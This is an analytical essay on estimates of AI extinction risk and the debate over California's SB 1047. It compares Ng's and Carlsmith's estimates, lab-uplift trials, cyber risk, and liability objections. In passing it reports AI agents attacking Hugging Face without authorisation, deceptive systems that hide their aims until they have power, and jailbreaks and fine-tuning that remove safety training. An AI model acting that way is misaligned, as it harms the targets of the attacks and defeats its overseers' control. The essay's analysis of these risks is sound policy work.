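The first step is about alignment, and the other two are about containment, meaning whether anyone or anything stops a misaligned system before it kills everyone. The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. The last column shows how much a state law that averts one ten-thousandth of the risk would be worth to Californians, on Jones's valuation.

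| Assumption | Goes rogue | Others fail to stop it | Gains the means | Risk over a century | Value of the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng's figures | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10 million | $3,900 |
| Alignment is certain to fail | 100% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | $3.9 million |
| Containment is certain to fail | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 1 in 1,000 | $39 million |
| Less optimism at every step | 10% | 50% | 10% | 1 in 200 | $195 million |

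Ng's estimate depends more on containment, which lowers it by a factor of 10,000, than on alignment, which lowers it by a factor of 1,000. Someone who accepted his second and third figures could be certain that alignment will fail and still put the risk of extinction at only 1 in 10,000. That person would value a law that averted so little of the risk at about $4 million as protection against extinction, which might be less than the cost of compliance.

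The estimate in the last row is 50,000 times higher than Ng's, but someone with those views isn't pessimistic about alignment, because they think there is a 90% chance that the world's top systems won't go rogue.

Ng's reasons for the first figure are weak. He wrote that advanced systems already know that people want them to obey laws and not cause harm, and he cited the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the claim that AI is already very good at avoiding accidental harm. But a system can know what people want without acting on it. His evidence also came from 2023 systems, but his estimate covers a century. If companies built 100 leading systems over the century and each had a 0.1 percent chance of going rogue, the chance that at least one would do so would be nearly 10 percent.

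Thubron reported in *Google Brain co-founder tests AI doomsday threat* that, after the forum, Ng tried and failed to get ChatGPT to "kill us all". The test was reasonable, but one chatbot's behaviour in 2023 is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet.

Ng based the second figure on the growing ability of companies, universities and society to identify AI risks. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a small test of this. None of the agents is known to have wanted to harm people, so the incident is far from the first step as Ng defined it. But more than half of the agents joined the attack, and closed models failed to help when Hugging Face tried to defend itself. It instead used GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, according to *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, an issue of Ng's newsletter, The Batch. The incident supports his argument that defenders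 need open models, but it casts doubt on his assumption that other leading systems would almost always stop a rogue one.

### Steps that fail together and paths left out

Multiplying the three figures gives the right answer only if each is the probability of its step given that the earlier steps have happened. The second figure therefore has to be the probability of the second step given that a leading developer has already built a rogue system without catching the problem. In that case, the same failure may well have occurred at other developers, because companies train their models in similar ways.

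Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the standard training methods have a hidden flaw that makes leading systems go rogue, and that nothing else would. The first figure is still 0.1 percent, as Ng said. But if the flaw exists, the systems meant to raise the alarm probably have it too, so their chance of failing might be 50 percent. A system that has fooled its developers may also be unusually good at getting weapons, so the third figure might be 10 percent. The risk is then 1 in 20,000, or 500 times Ng's estimate, even though the chance that alignment fails has not changed.

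The calculation also covers only one path to extinction. It leaves out a weaker system that someone runs without safeguards, a group of systems that go wrong gradually, and a person who uses AI to build a weapon. Ng acknowledged the first gap and recommended similar estimates for other scenarios. When an estimate is this low, an overlooked path can matter more than a mistake in the numbers. A 1 percent chance that Ng missed an important path, with a 1 percent chance of extinction if he did, would add 1 in 10,000 to the risk, which is a thousand times his estimate.

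Ng wrote that people tend to overestimate the chance of disasters they can picture vividly, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's example of a tsunami hitting California. He thought this helped explain why even some AI scientists overestimate the risk. This bias is a good reason to distrust a number given without an argument, but a weaker reason to distrust an estimate with its steps laid out.

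More importantly for SB 1047, extinction is much harder to cause than any of the harms in the bill. Ng gave the third step a low probability because killing every human would probably require making the Earth uninhabitable. A cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure would not require that, and the AI would not need a goal that involves anyone's death. Someone could agree that the chance of extinction is 1 in 10 million and still think the harms in the bill are likely enough to justify the bill.

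### The same method gives 5 percent

Joseph Carlsmith, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), he estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential but does not necessarily kill everyone.

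He considered systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. And they understand what they could gain from having power over people. His argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the premises above it are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems by 2070 | 65% |
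| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 5.1 percent. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10 percent.

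Carlsmith's original figure is about 500,000 times Ng's. His first four premises have a joint probability of 13.5 percent, compared with 0.1 percent for Ng's first step, so he is 135 times more pessimistic about whether an AI will go badly wrong. His last two premises have a joint probability of 38 percent, compared with 0.01 percent for Ng's second and third steps, so he is 3,800 times more pessimistic about what happens next. The second gap is partly because Ng required everyone to die and Carlsmith did not. But Carlsmith's fourth premise already includes a trillion dollars of damage, which means some attempts at containment have failed by that point, so the comparison understates their disagreement over containment.

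Carlsmith was less pessimistic about alignment than his total might suggest. He thought it might not be "that hard" to remove many tendencies to seek power by selecting strongly against them during training, and he expected ordinary testing to catch many problems, so he gave the third premise only 40 percent. If he had been certain that alignment would be much harder, his total would have risen to about 13 percent. If he had put the premise at 5 percent, his total would have been 0.6 percent, still 64,000 times Ng's figure. Someone optimistic about alignment can therefore reach a much higher estimate than Ng's by being less confident than Ng about everything else.

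The first four premises are also closer to what the bill covered. They imply a 13.5 percent chance that by 2070 misaligned AI does at least $1 trillion of damage, which is 2,000 times the bill's $500 million threshold.

Carlsmith did not measure any of these probabilities, and he warned readers to hold them "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, his total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and even his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it. He also warned that people may underestimate how strongly the premises are correlated, and that adding premises tends to lower an estimate because people hesitate to call any of them nearly certain, and ten premises at 90 percent each multiply to only 35 percent.

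Two careful people can thus use the same method and get answers that differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands. The method is useful for showing where they disagree. In this case, a better argument about whether people could stop a misaligned AI would narrow the gap more than one about whether alignment is easy.

### Can a chatbot help a novice in the laboratory?

Ng's arguments about misuse don't rely on alignment. He wrote that if you ask ChatGPT how to win an Olympic medal, it will sensibly tell you to find a good coach and train hard, but winning one will still be very difficult. He thought the same was true of biological weapons, because the laboratory work, experiments and distribution would remain hard. Most of the biologists he had consulted seemed to agree.

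Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested part of this claim in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience access to an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use LLMs and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without LLMs. The LLMs were the best available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, switched off.

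The participants worked alone on tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells. Four people with LLMs (5.2 percent) and five without them (6.6 percent) completed all three, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

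LLMs may have helped with parts of the work. In the group that had them, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. They also tended to complete more of the steps in each task. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that an LLM multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both no benefit and a doubling.

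This result is good evidence for Ng's view that written advice is a poor substitute for practical skill. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM, and the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials. The safety classifiers were off, so they can't explain the result. The main obstacle for participants was the difficulty of the work.

But the trial was too small to settle the question. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group to complete the core tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting the effect if LLMs doubled the odds.

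The results also apply to novices using models from mid-2025. A trained biologist might ask better questions and notice wrong answers, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But the researchers made the job easier by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks. They did not ask anyone to design or spread a weapon, and they warned against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

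Ng also suggested a possible early warning. He argued that AI will probably let rich pharmaceutical companies create many new cures quickly and cheaply before it lets a small terrorist group create dangerous organisms. This order is plausible because the companies have more money and expertise. However, new drugs, unlike weapons, must go through years of trials, so officials would need to watch what companies can make in the laboratory rather than wait for new medicines to reach patients.

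### Do cyber defenders gain the most?

In his 2023 statement, Ng argued that if AI makes software flaws easier to find, the advantage lies with defenders, who can fix them. His example was open-source software, which anyone can inspect and whose flaws, he wrote, get patched quickly. His main worry was a mismatch in resources, such as a nation state using advanced AI to attack a regional bank that has nothing comparable to defend itself with.

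In *AI Regulations Must Balance Innovation and Risk*, Ng (2026) called Anthropic's Mythos model a significant step forward in finding software flaws automatically. He expected defenders to benefit in the long run, but he saw a "legitimate risk" that attackers may first exploit flaws that defenders have not had the resources to find and fix. He accepted a White House order that set up voluntary sharing of frontier models with the government. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* noted that the White House had reportedly asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, apparently because it feared what the wrong people would do with the model's hacking abilities.

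The long run and the transition can differ greatly. Suppose people find 10 serious flaws a month in a widely used program, and each takes a month to patch everywhere. About 10 known flaws are then open to attack at any time. If AI raises the rate to 100 a month, about 100 will be open, unless defenders cut the patching time to three days. Without faster patching, that number will fall only when the program starts to run out of flaws, which may take years if its developers keep adding code.

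Ng's long-run prediction may be right, but a law also has to deal with the transition. Many organisations are slow to patch their systems, and for them a flaw everyone can find is worse than one nobody has noticed. The Hugging Face attack shows that even a company full of AI specialists can be vulnerable. But one incident can't show whether defenders or attackers gain more overall, because nobody hears about most of the attacks AI helps to prevent.

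Ng's concession also shows that he judges misuse separately from extinction. In the same letter, he called human extinction a science-fiction narrative that lobbyists use to win burdensome rules, then wrote that this time the risk, from cyberattacks, was real. In the earlier formula, he puts m near zero but accepts that u is not near zero for cyberattacks. His case against a bill that covers cyberattacks therefore needs a reason other than negligible risk. He often argues that governments should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself.

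### Ng on catastrophic risk in 2025 and 2026

Ng has not become more worried about extinction. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom* (2025), he wrote that some people who know a lot about AI describe takeover scenarios "based less on science than science fiction". He accused companies of using such fears to burden their competitors with regulation, and he accused a few entrepreneurs of using them to interest investors.

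He repeated this on Bloomberg TV in September 2026, saying he was "quite dismayed" by a new wave of warnings from researchers and executives. According to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, he again accepted that cybersecurity threats were real and wanted the industry to work on "practical engineering problems".

Some of those warnings came from people whose estimates are far higher than Ng's. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said there was a greater than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. That is more than a million times Ng's estimate, over a period one-tenth as long.

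Ng's explanation that businesses profit from fear fits some of these people better than others. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and turn out safe. In September he said he now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He was joining OpenAI's nonprofit safety team, so he isn't independent of the industry. But his public change of mind is hard to dismiss as a sales pitch, though it doesn't show that he is right.

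At a conference in New Delhi in October, Ng called it "ridiculous" for a business to say that its technology could wipe out humanity. NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026) reported that he also described the Hugging Face attack as "engineering problems to be solved" and credited OpenAI with taking the security of its agents more seriously. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*, had argued more broadly that every company should rethink how it secures AI agents.

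Like LeCun, Ng compared AI with aircraft, which engineers made safe by fixing one problem after another. He said AI is "in the middle of that process". This is a more modest claim than the one behind his 0.1 percent figure. In 2023 he argued that AI systems already knew how to behave, while in 2026 he said there was important engineering work to do "to corral the AI systems". But engineering problems can be hard, as fusion power is, and engineers may not solve this one before it does serious damage.

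Ng also said that nobody blames the hammer when someone dents a wall with it, and that the people who run AI systems should likewise take responsibility for them. He warned that businesses have an incentive to say "my rogue AI did it". The comparison poorly describes agents that attack a company nobody told them to attack, since a hammer doesn't choose what it hits. It makes more sense as a rule about liability, and that rule would make just as much sense if alignment were very hard, because a company that can't predict what its agents will do has even more reason to contain them.

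## Researchers who put present harms first

Some critics of SB 1047 said little about how likely a catastrophe was. They complained that legislators were preparing for hypothetical disasters while AI was already hurting people. Employers use hiring software that may give women or older applicants lower scores, fraudsters clone people's voices to ask their relatives for money, and teenagers make fake nude pictures of classmates. Technology firms also pay people very little to sort violent images so that models can learn to recognise them.

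Li made this complaint three weeks before the legislature passed the bill. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024), she wrote that "most alarmingly" the bill did not address the potential harms of AI, "including bias and deepfakes". Most of her article was about open models, university research and developers' liability. She said she was not against governing AI and offered to work with Wiener on a better law. She gave no estimate of catastrophic risk and did not claim that AI systems are easy to control.

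Alex Hanna, head of research at the nonprofit Distributed AI Research, thought the bill showed that California's lawmakers cared too much about existential risk and too little about discrimination. According to KQED's *How California Lawmakers’ AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct*, she would rather they considered banning facial recognition in criminal investigations, where it has already led to racial discrimination.

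### Opponents of the bill and critics of its premises

Not everyone who shares this view campaigned against the bill. After the veto, Ng thanked the bill's opponents in a letter to his readers, *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, naming LeCun, Li, Tan and several investors and entrepreneurs. He mentioned Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, only for her remark that people had co-opted the term "AI safety" for speculative risks. He did not mention Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton. Ng said there were far too many opponents to name, so these three may have campaigned against the bill too, but his letter gives no reason to think they did.

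In June 2023, before the bill existed, Mitchell and LeCun argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark at a Munk Debates event in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. The commentary *Munk AI debate* reports that she suggested in her opening and closing statements that even talking about the possibility was a dangerous distraction from misinformation and bias. It objects that by this logic "everything distracts from everything", so that climate change would be a distraction from obesity. That answers the claim as stated, but Mitchell could reply that the harms of AI compete for the same few regulators and experts, while climate change and obesity mostly don't.

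In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, a conversation with Narayanan at Princeton, Mitchell said that even OpenAI's engineers don't fully understand why ChatGPT behaves as it does. Narayanan compared AI testing to car testing before independent crash tests and called for third-party evaluation. Mitchell agreed that leaving safety tests to car makers "didn't end well". Someone who thought these systems were easy to control would have less reason to want outsiders to test them.

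In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the bill's opponents included self-interested companies but also scholars and advocates for progress. In their experience, many of the scholars and advocates mainly thought that the government was exceeding its legitimate authority, because its reasons for the bill did not convince people who rejected the unstated premises behind them. A person could make that objection without having any view on alignment.

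### Three claims behind the complaint

People who put present harms first may be making any of three claims:

- Catastrophe is improbable.
- Nobody can know how probable it is.
- Attention to catastrophe crowds out work on present harms.

None of these arguments for putting present harms first implies that alignment is easy. Researchers may consider the risk of losing control low because they doubt AI's capabilities, as LeCun does with LLMs, or because they are confident in containment, as Ng is. If nobody can know the probability of losing control, nobody can be sure that alignment is easy, because easy alignment would be a good reason to call that probability low. Legislators have limited time however hard alignment is. If anything, bias is evidence that alignment is difficult, because a hiring system that marks down women is usually failing to do what its designers intended.

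Putting present harms first is also not a reason to reject a bill about catastrophes, because a legislature can often pass laws on both. The Nation (2024) compared objecting that such a bill leaves out present harms to rejecting a wildfire bill because it doesn't address floods. The comparison works unless passing the wildfire bill makes a flood bill less likely.

If it does, the loss belongs in K, the cost of the bill in the earlier formula. In the invented example, the bill had a benefit of $1 billion and, in the middle row of the table, a cost of $0.7 billion. Suppose passing it makes the legislature 20 percentage points less likely to pass a law against AI fraud worth $2 billion. The expected loss is $0.4 billion, which raises the total cost to $1.1 billion, so the bill is no longer worth passing. If the chance falls by only 10 points and alignment is just as hard, the total cost is $0.9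 billion and the bill is still worth passing.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI will transform society as electricity and the internet did, gradually and with people in control. If so, they argue, the most important risks are discrimination, job losses, worse working conditions, mass surveillance and the concentration of power. These come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends.

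They call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative risk they discuss, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research might settle it, not that it is improbable. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 percent chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because more observation probably wouldn't show whether it will happen.

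They do offer reasons to expect control to succeed. They write that a robot told to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible might steal them, but its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. A deceptive system that behaves well until it has enough power is harder to catch. They call this "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", because developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect deception.

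This part of their case does depend on some optimism about alignment. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls the belief that controlling AI needs no technical breakthroughs "deeply wrong". The Hugging Face break-in is mixed evidence. The agents attacked during a test, which is when Narayanan and Kapoor expect faults to appear. But the behaviour had emerged more than two months earlier, so OpenAI did not respond with the immediate shutdown and redesign that the two researchers predict for the thieving robot.

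Narayanan and Kapoor are pessimistic about using alignment to prevent misuse. They call attempts to train models to refuse harmful requests "extremely brittle" and think this probably can't be fixed, because whether a request is harmful often depends on information the model doesn't have. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords. They therefore want most of the protection to be outside the model, in email filters, better-defended networks and checks on people who order biological materials. They expect the same defences to help against misaligned AI.

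Kapoor and Narayanan's policy proposals overlap with SB 1047 more than the argument over its premises suggests. However AI develops, they support transparency rules for developers of high-stakes systems, reporting of harmful incidents and protection for whistleblowers, all of which SB 1047 included in some form. In a later essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they add auditing to the measures they support in common with people who fear AI more than they do. They would probably object most to the bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, because they think restricting toolmakers to prevent other people's misuse needs an especially strong justification.

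### Probabilities that nobody can check

In an earlier essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that officials should not base laws on estimates of the chance of extinction by AI, because those estimates rest on personal judgment. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of past accidents, but no past cases resemble extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids by combining physics with records of small impacts, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or whether people will lose control of it.

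Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterward, a quarter of the AI experts still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while half of the superforecasters put it at 0.38 percent or less.

A forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't show whether to trust their estimates of tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster who knows the true probability of every event and a second who is identical except that she never gives a figure below 1 percent. With a common scoring method, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better. Someone excellent at predicting elections could therefore exaggerate tiny risks a thousandfold without anyone noticing.

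This is a strong argument against treating any one figure as a fact, whether Ng's 1 in 10 million or Carlsmith's 5 percent, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. A reader commented under the essay that uncertainty "cuts both ways", and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could then be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. They had already said in a footnote that the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict people's freedom. That is a principle about government, and someone who thinks companies should have to justify imposing a risk on everyone else will put the burden on them.

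Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to adopt policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible. A person applying that standard could reject SB 1047 or support the parts that meet it.

### Does fear of catastrophe crowd out other concerns?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested one version of the crowding-out claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

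In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, one group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's present dangers or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the texts would differ in content but not in tone. Across the experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

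The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They also made people think AI more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, although the 0.12 rise could be due to chance. Participants still thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

One exception came in May, when people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing. In June the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and could easily have been chance. The two results average to a fall of less than 0.2 points, so any such distraction was probably small.

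*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* concludes from the study that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That is too strong, because public concern is a poor measure of how legislators spend their time. A participant can give every harm a high rating, but a committee that spends an afternoon on one bill can't spend it on another. Reading five headlines once is also very different from being lobbied for years, and committee chairs, donors and expert advisers, as well as voters, influence what a legislature discusses. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said more modestly that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

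California legislators introduced more than 50 AI bills in 2024, according to The Nation, many of them on present harms. Newsom signed some on deepfakes, so SB 1047 did not stop the state from acting on one of the two harms Li named. But this record can't show whether a stronger law on discrimination would have passed if SB 1047 had not got "the most noise", as Hanna put it.

Critics also say that talk of extinction makes AI look more powerful and so attracts investment, which worsens present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether the talk came before the investment. ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction, in which case less talk of extinction would have done little to reduce the investment.

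### Gary Marcus and other unlikely supporters

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares much of this outlook. He has long argued that LLMs are unreliable and will not lead to general intelligence, and he told the Senate in 2023 that AI poses many risks, including bias, disinformation and invasion of privacy. Yet he supported SB 1047, writing in *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* that it had to pass even though it was too narrow and the August amendments had weakened it.

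He thought the bill would protect whistleblowers, remind companies that they could be liable for careless work, and show that a state could regulate AI without driving the industry away. These reasons did not depend on a high estimate of catastrophic risk. He also did not assume that alignment was easy, since he hoped the bill would make companies take alignment more seriously.

A commenter under his post was equally doubtful about LLMs but drew the opposite conclusion about the bill. The commenter wrote that LLMs can only model language, so the bill would have the state endorse industry hype. The two disagreed mainly about what the law would do.

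Some supporters of SB 1047 may not have believed in catastrophic risk at all. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA endorsed the bill in a letter that, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, seemed to be mostly about copied voices and lost jobs, although a later open letter focused more on existential risk. Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047* claims that some actors dismissed catastrophic risk and backed the bill because they disliked AI.

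### The best case for putting present harms first

Marcus also made the present-harms side's best argument about crowding out. If the bill passed, he warned, legislators would be tempted to say "Great, AI has been taken care of". This kind of crowding out can happen without any change in public opinion. A politician who has won a hard fight over one AI law may be reluctant to pursue another, and officials who hire staff to assess weapons risks may have nobody who can investigate a biased hiring system. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave such questions about funding, expertise and regulatory attention open.

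Laws on present harms might also reduce the risk of catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from existing AI can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country where nobody trusts official information may respond badly to a pandemic. If that is right, a legislator who can't tell whether the catastrophic risk is 5 percent or close to zero has a reason to begin with laws on present harms, which help people now and may also help in a disaster.

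This argument is strongest when a legislature has to choose between a safety bill and laws on present harms. Supporting it requires evidence that a particular safety bill would displace better laws, and the record from California in 2024 doesn't provide it. Laws on present harms also protect against some disasters much better than others. A ban on fake pornography would do almost nothing to stop someone from using a model to make a pathogen.

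## Objections that stand even if catastrophic risk is granted

Someone who accepts that AI could cause a catastrophe can still think SB 1047 was the wrong way to prevent one. As an invented example, suppose the models the bill covered had a 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, through either misuse or loss of control. If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the bill would avert a tenth of the harm, its expected benefit would be 0.05 × 0.1 × $1 trillion, or $5 billion.

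In the counterfactual test described earlier, a higher risk weakens objections about cost but doesn't affect the claim that a bill would prevent nothing. Other objections become reasons to want the bill, or a stricter one, for anyone who grants the risk. The objection that a bill would itself make catastrophe more likely matters more when the risk is already high.

| Objection | What it says is wrong with the bill | Effect of granting a 5 percent risk |
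|---|---|---|
| Developers can't foresee every use | costs too much | weakened |
| Companies will stop releasing open-weight models | costs too much | weakened |
| Open-weight models make AI safer | adds to the risk | stronger if true, reversed if attackers gain more than defenders |
| Computing power and cost are poor measures of danger | misses dangerous models | reversed |
| Rules belong on applications | aims at the wrong target | weakened |
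| Safety science is immature | may require the wrong things | independent for detailed rules, reversed for testing and reporting |
| A state should not act alone | comes from the wrong legislature | independent, but weakened by a long wait for Congress |
| Rules entrench large firms | reduces competition | weakened, unless concentrated power is itself the danger |

### Anthropic's letter of July 2024

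Anthropic (2024) wrote to the State Assembly on 23 July 2024 that it saw a "strong likelihood" that AI systems would soon be capable of catastrophic harm, through misuse and by acting destructively on their own. It thought private companies had too little incentive to manage these risks, but it did not support the bill as it then stood.

Anthropic's main complaint was that the state could seek large penalties over the content of a company's safety plan before anyone had been harmed. Anthropic's leaders had spent months drafting their own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that a new state agency with no experience of building frontier models might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe. It proposed that companies write and publish their own plans, and share liability if a poor plan materially contributed to a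 catastrophe.

Anthropic agreed that the danger was real but objected to the bill's cost and doubted its effectiveness. The bill would have covered Anthropic, so the company also had an interest in lighter rules. But it wanted to keep the threat of liability, which other opponents disliked most.

Relying on lawsuits after harm occurs works less well as the possible loss grows. A company worth $50 billion cannot pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent one. A severe enough catastrophe may also leave no functioning courts. People who take extreme risks seriously therefore have a reason to want some enforcement before any harm occurs, even if the state will sometimes get the details wrong.

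### Liability for uses nobody foresaw

Li objected that the bill would hold a developer liable when someone else misused its model. She thought developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", could not predict every possible use. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a similar argument about an earlier draft. *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024) argues that a model is a general-purpose tool, like a word processor or a web browser, and that its maker cannot ensure that nobody will do harm with it.

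*Blenders Versus Bombs* (Ng, 2024) uses the example of an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. If the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would either close down or make motors too small to be useful. We might have fewer guided bombs, but we would also lose blenders and dialysis machines.

SB 1047 did not make developers liable for every harmful use. Marcus replied to Li that the bill covered only a few very serious harms and required reasonable safeguards, not perfect ones. Russell, Yu, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* that a developer would owe damages for such a harm only if it had failed to take reasonable care.

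Some of the criticism applied better to earlier drafts than to the final text. The April draft (California Legislature, 2024) offered a "limited duty exemption" for models whose developers could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", even after later modification. Ng's letter attacked the term "hazardous capability", which does not appear in the final text.

Opponents also exaggerated what the drafts required. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California’s AI safety bill* (2024) discusses the claim that developers would have to guarantee their models' safety. The draft at the time required "reasonable assurance" and stated that this did not mean certainty. Perjury requires a person to state something they know is false, so a developer could not have gone to jail for an honest mistake, although some critics claimed otherwise.

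But the final text still left developers open to lawsuits. In a second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng (2024) worried that a jury might decide years later, when views about AI had changed, that a developer's precautions had not been reasonable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Guide to SB 1047* that developers would also remain responsible for versions of their models that other people fine-tuned for less than $10 million. Brookings notes that people could remove the safeguards from the leading open models of the time in 45 minutes for less than $2.50. A company that published a model's weights could therefore be sued over a stranger's cheap modification, and would have to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care.

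Anthropic gave the best reply to the comparison with motors in its July letter. A laptop manufacturer cannot realistically stop a terrorist from using its laptop to plan an attack, but an AI developer can in principle train a model to refuse to help. Anthropic concluded that developers have a duty to investigate catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps to prevent them.

That reply assumes some success at alignment, which Ng doubted. In the same letter as the motor example, he wrote that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes an open model's safety training. He added that "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's refusals, worked even on closed models that their developers had properly aligned. So Ng opposed the bill partly because part of alignment was unsolved, which is nearly the opposite of the usual explanation. He could still think a rogue AI very unlikely.

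If Ng is right that developers can't make a powerful model refuse dangerous requests, it would be unfair to blame them for misuse that nobody could prevent when the model can do little harm. But if the model could help someone kill thousands of people, the developer may have to keep the weights private or not release the model at all.

Russell and colleagues argued that liability would stop a release only if the developer thought the risk was too high. They overlooked the benefits to other people. Suppose that releasing a model would earn its developer $50 million, benefit users by $1 billion and cause $100 million in expected harm. Society would gain from the release, but a developer who expects to pay for all the harm won't release the model. If the release instead carried a 5 percent chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, its expected harm would be $50 billion, and even a developer who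 counted the users' benefits should not release it.

Ng's complaint about cost also contains an estimate of the risk. He asked whether startups should have to hire lawyers and auditors "to guard against purely hypothetical risks", according to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*. Without the words "purely hypothetical", the question is much harder to answer. (Few startups would have trained a covered model anyway.)

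In a comment attached to an open letter asking for a veto, Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, predicted that companies would avoid lawsuits by copying one another's precautions, which would discourage new approaches to safety. This objection to liability gets stronger as catastrophic risk rises. But a court would have considered more than how a company compared with its competitors, so copying would not have been a sure defence.

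### Open-weight models and academic research

Critics said the bill would end the release of powerful open-weight models by making developers liable for misuse and by requiring them to be able to shut their models down.

The objection about shutdowns was reasonable when critics first made it. *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, from the AI Alliance, a group whose members include IBM and Meta, pointed out that a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. An early draft of the bill exempted some models from the shutdown duty, but the group thought few, if any, would qualify, because developers would have to rule out dangers created by other people's modifications. An Assembly committee later removed this exemption, according to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill.

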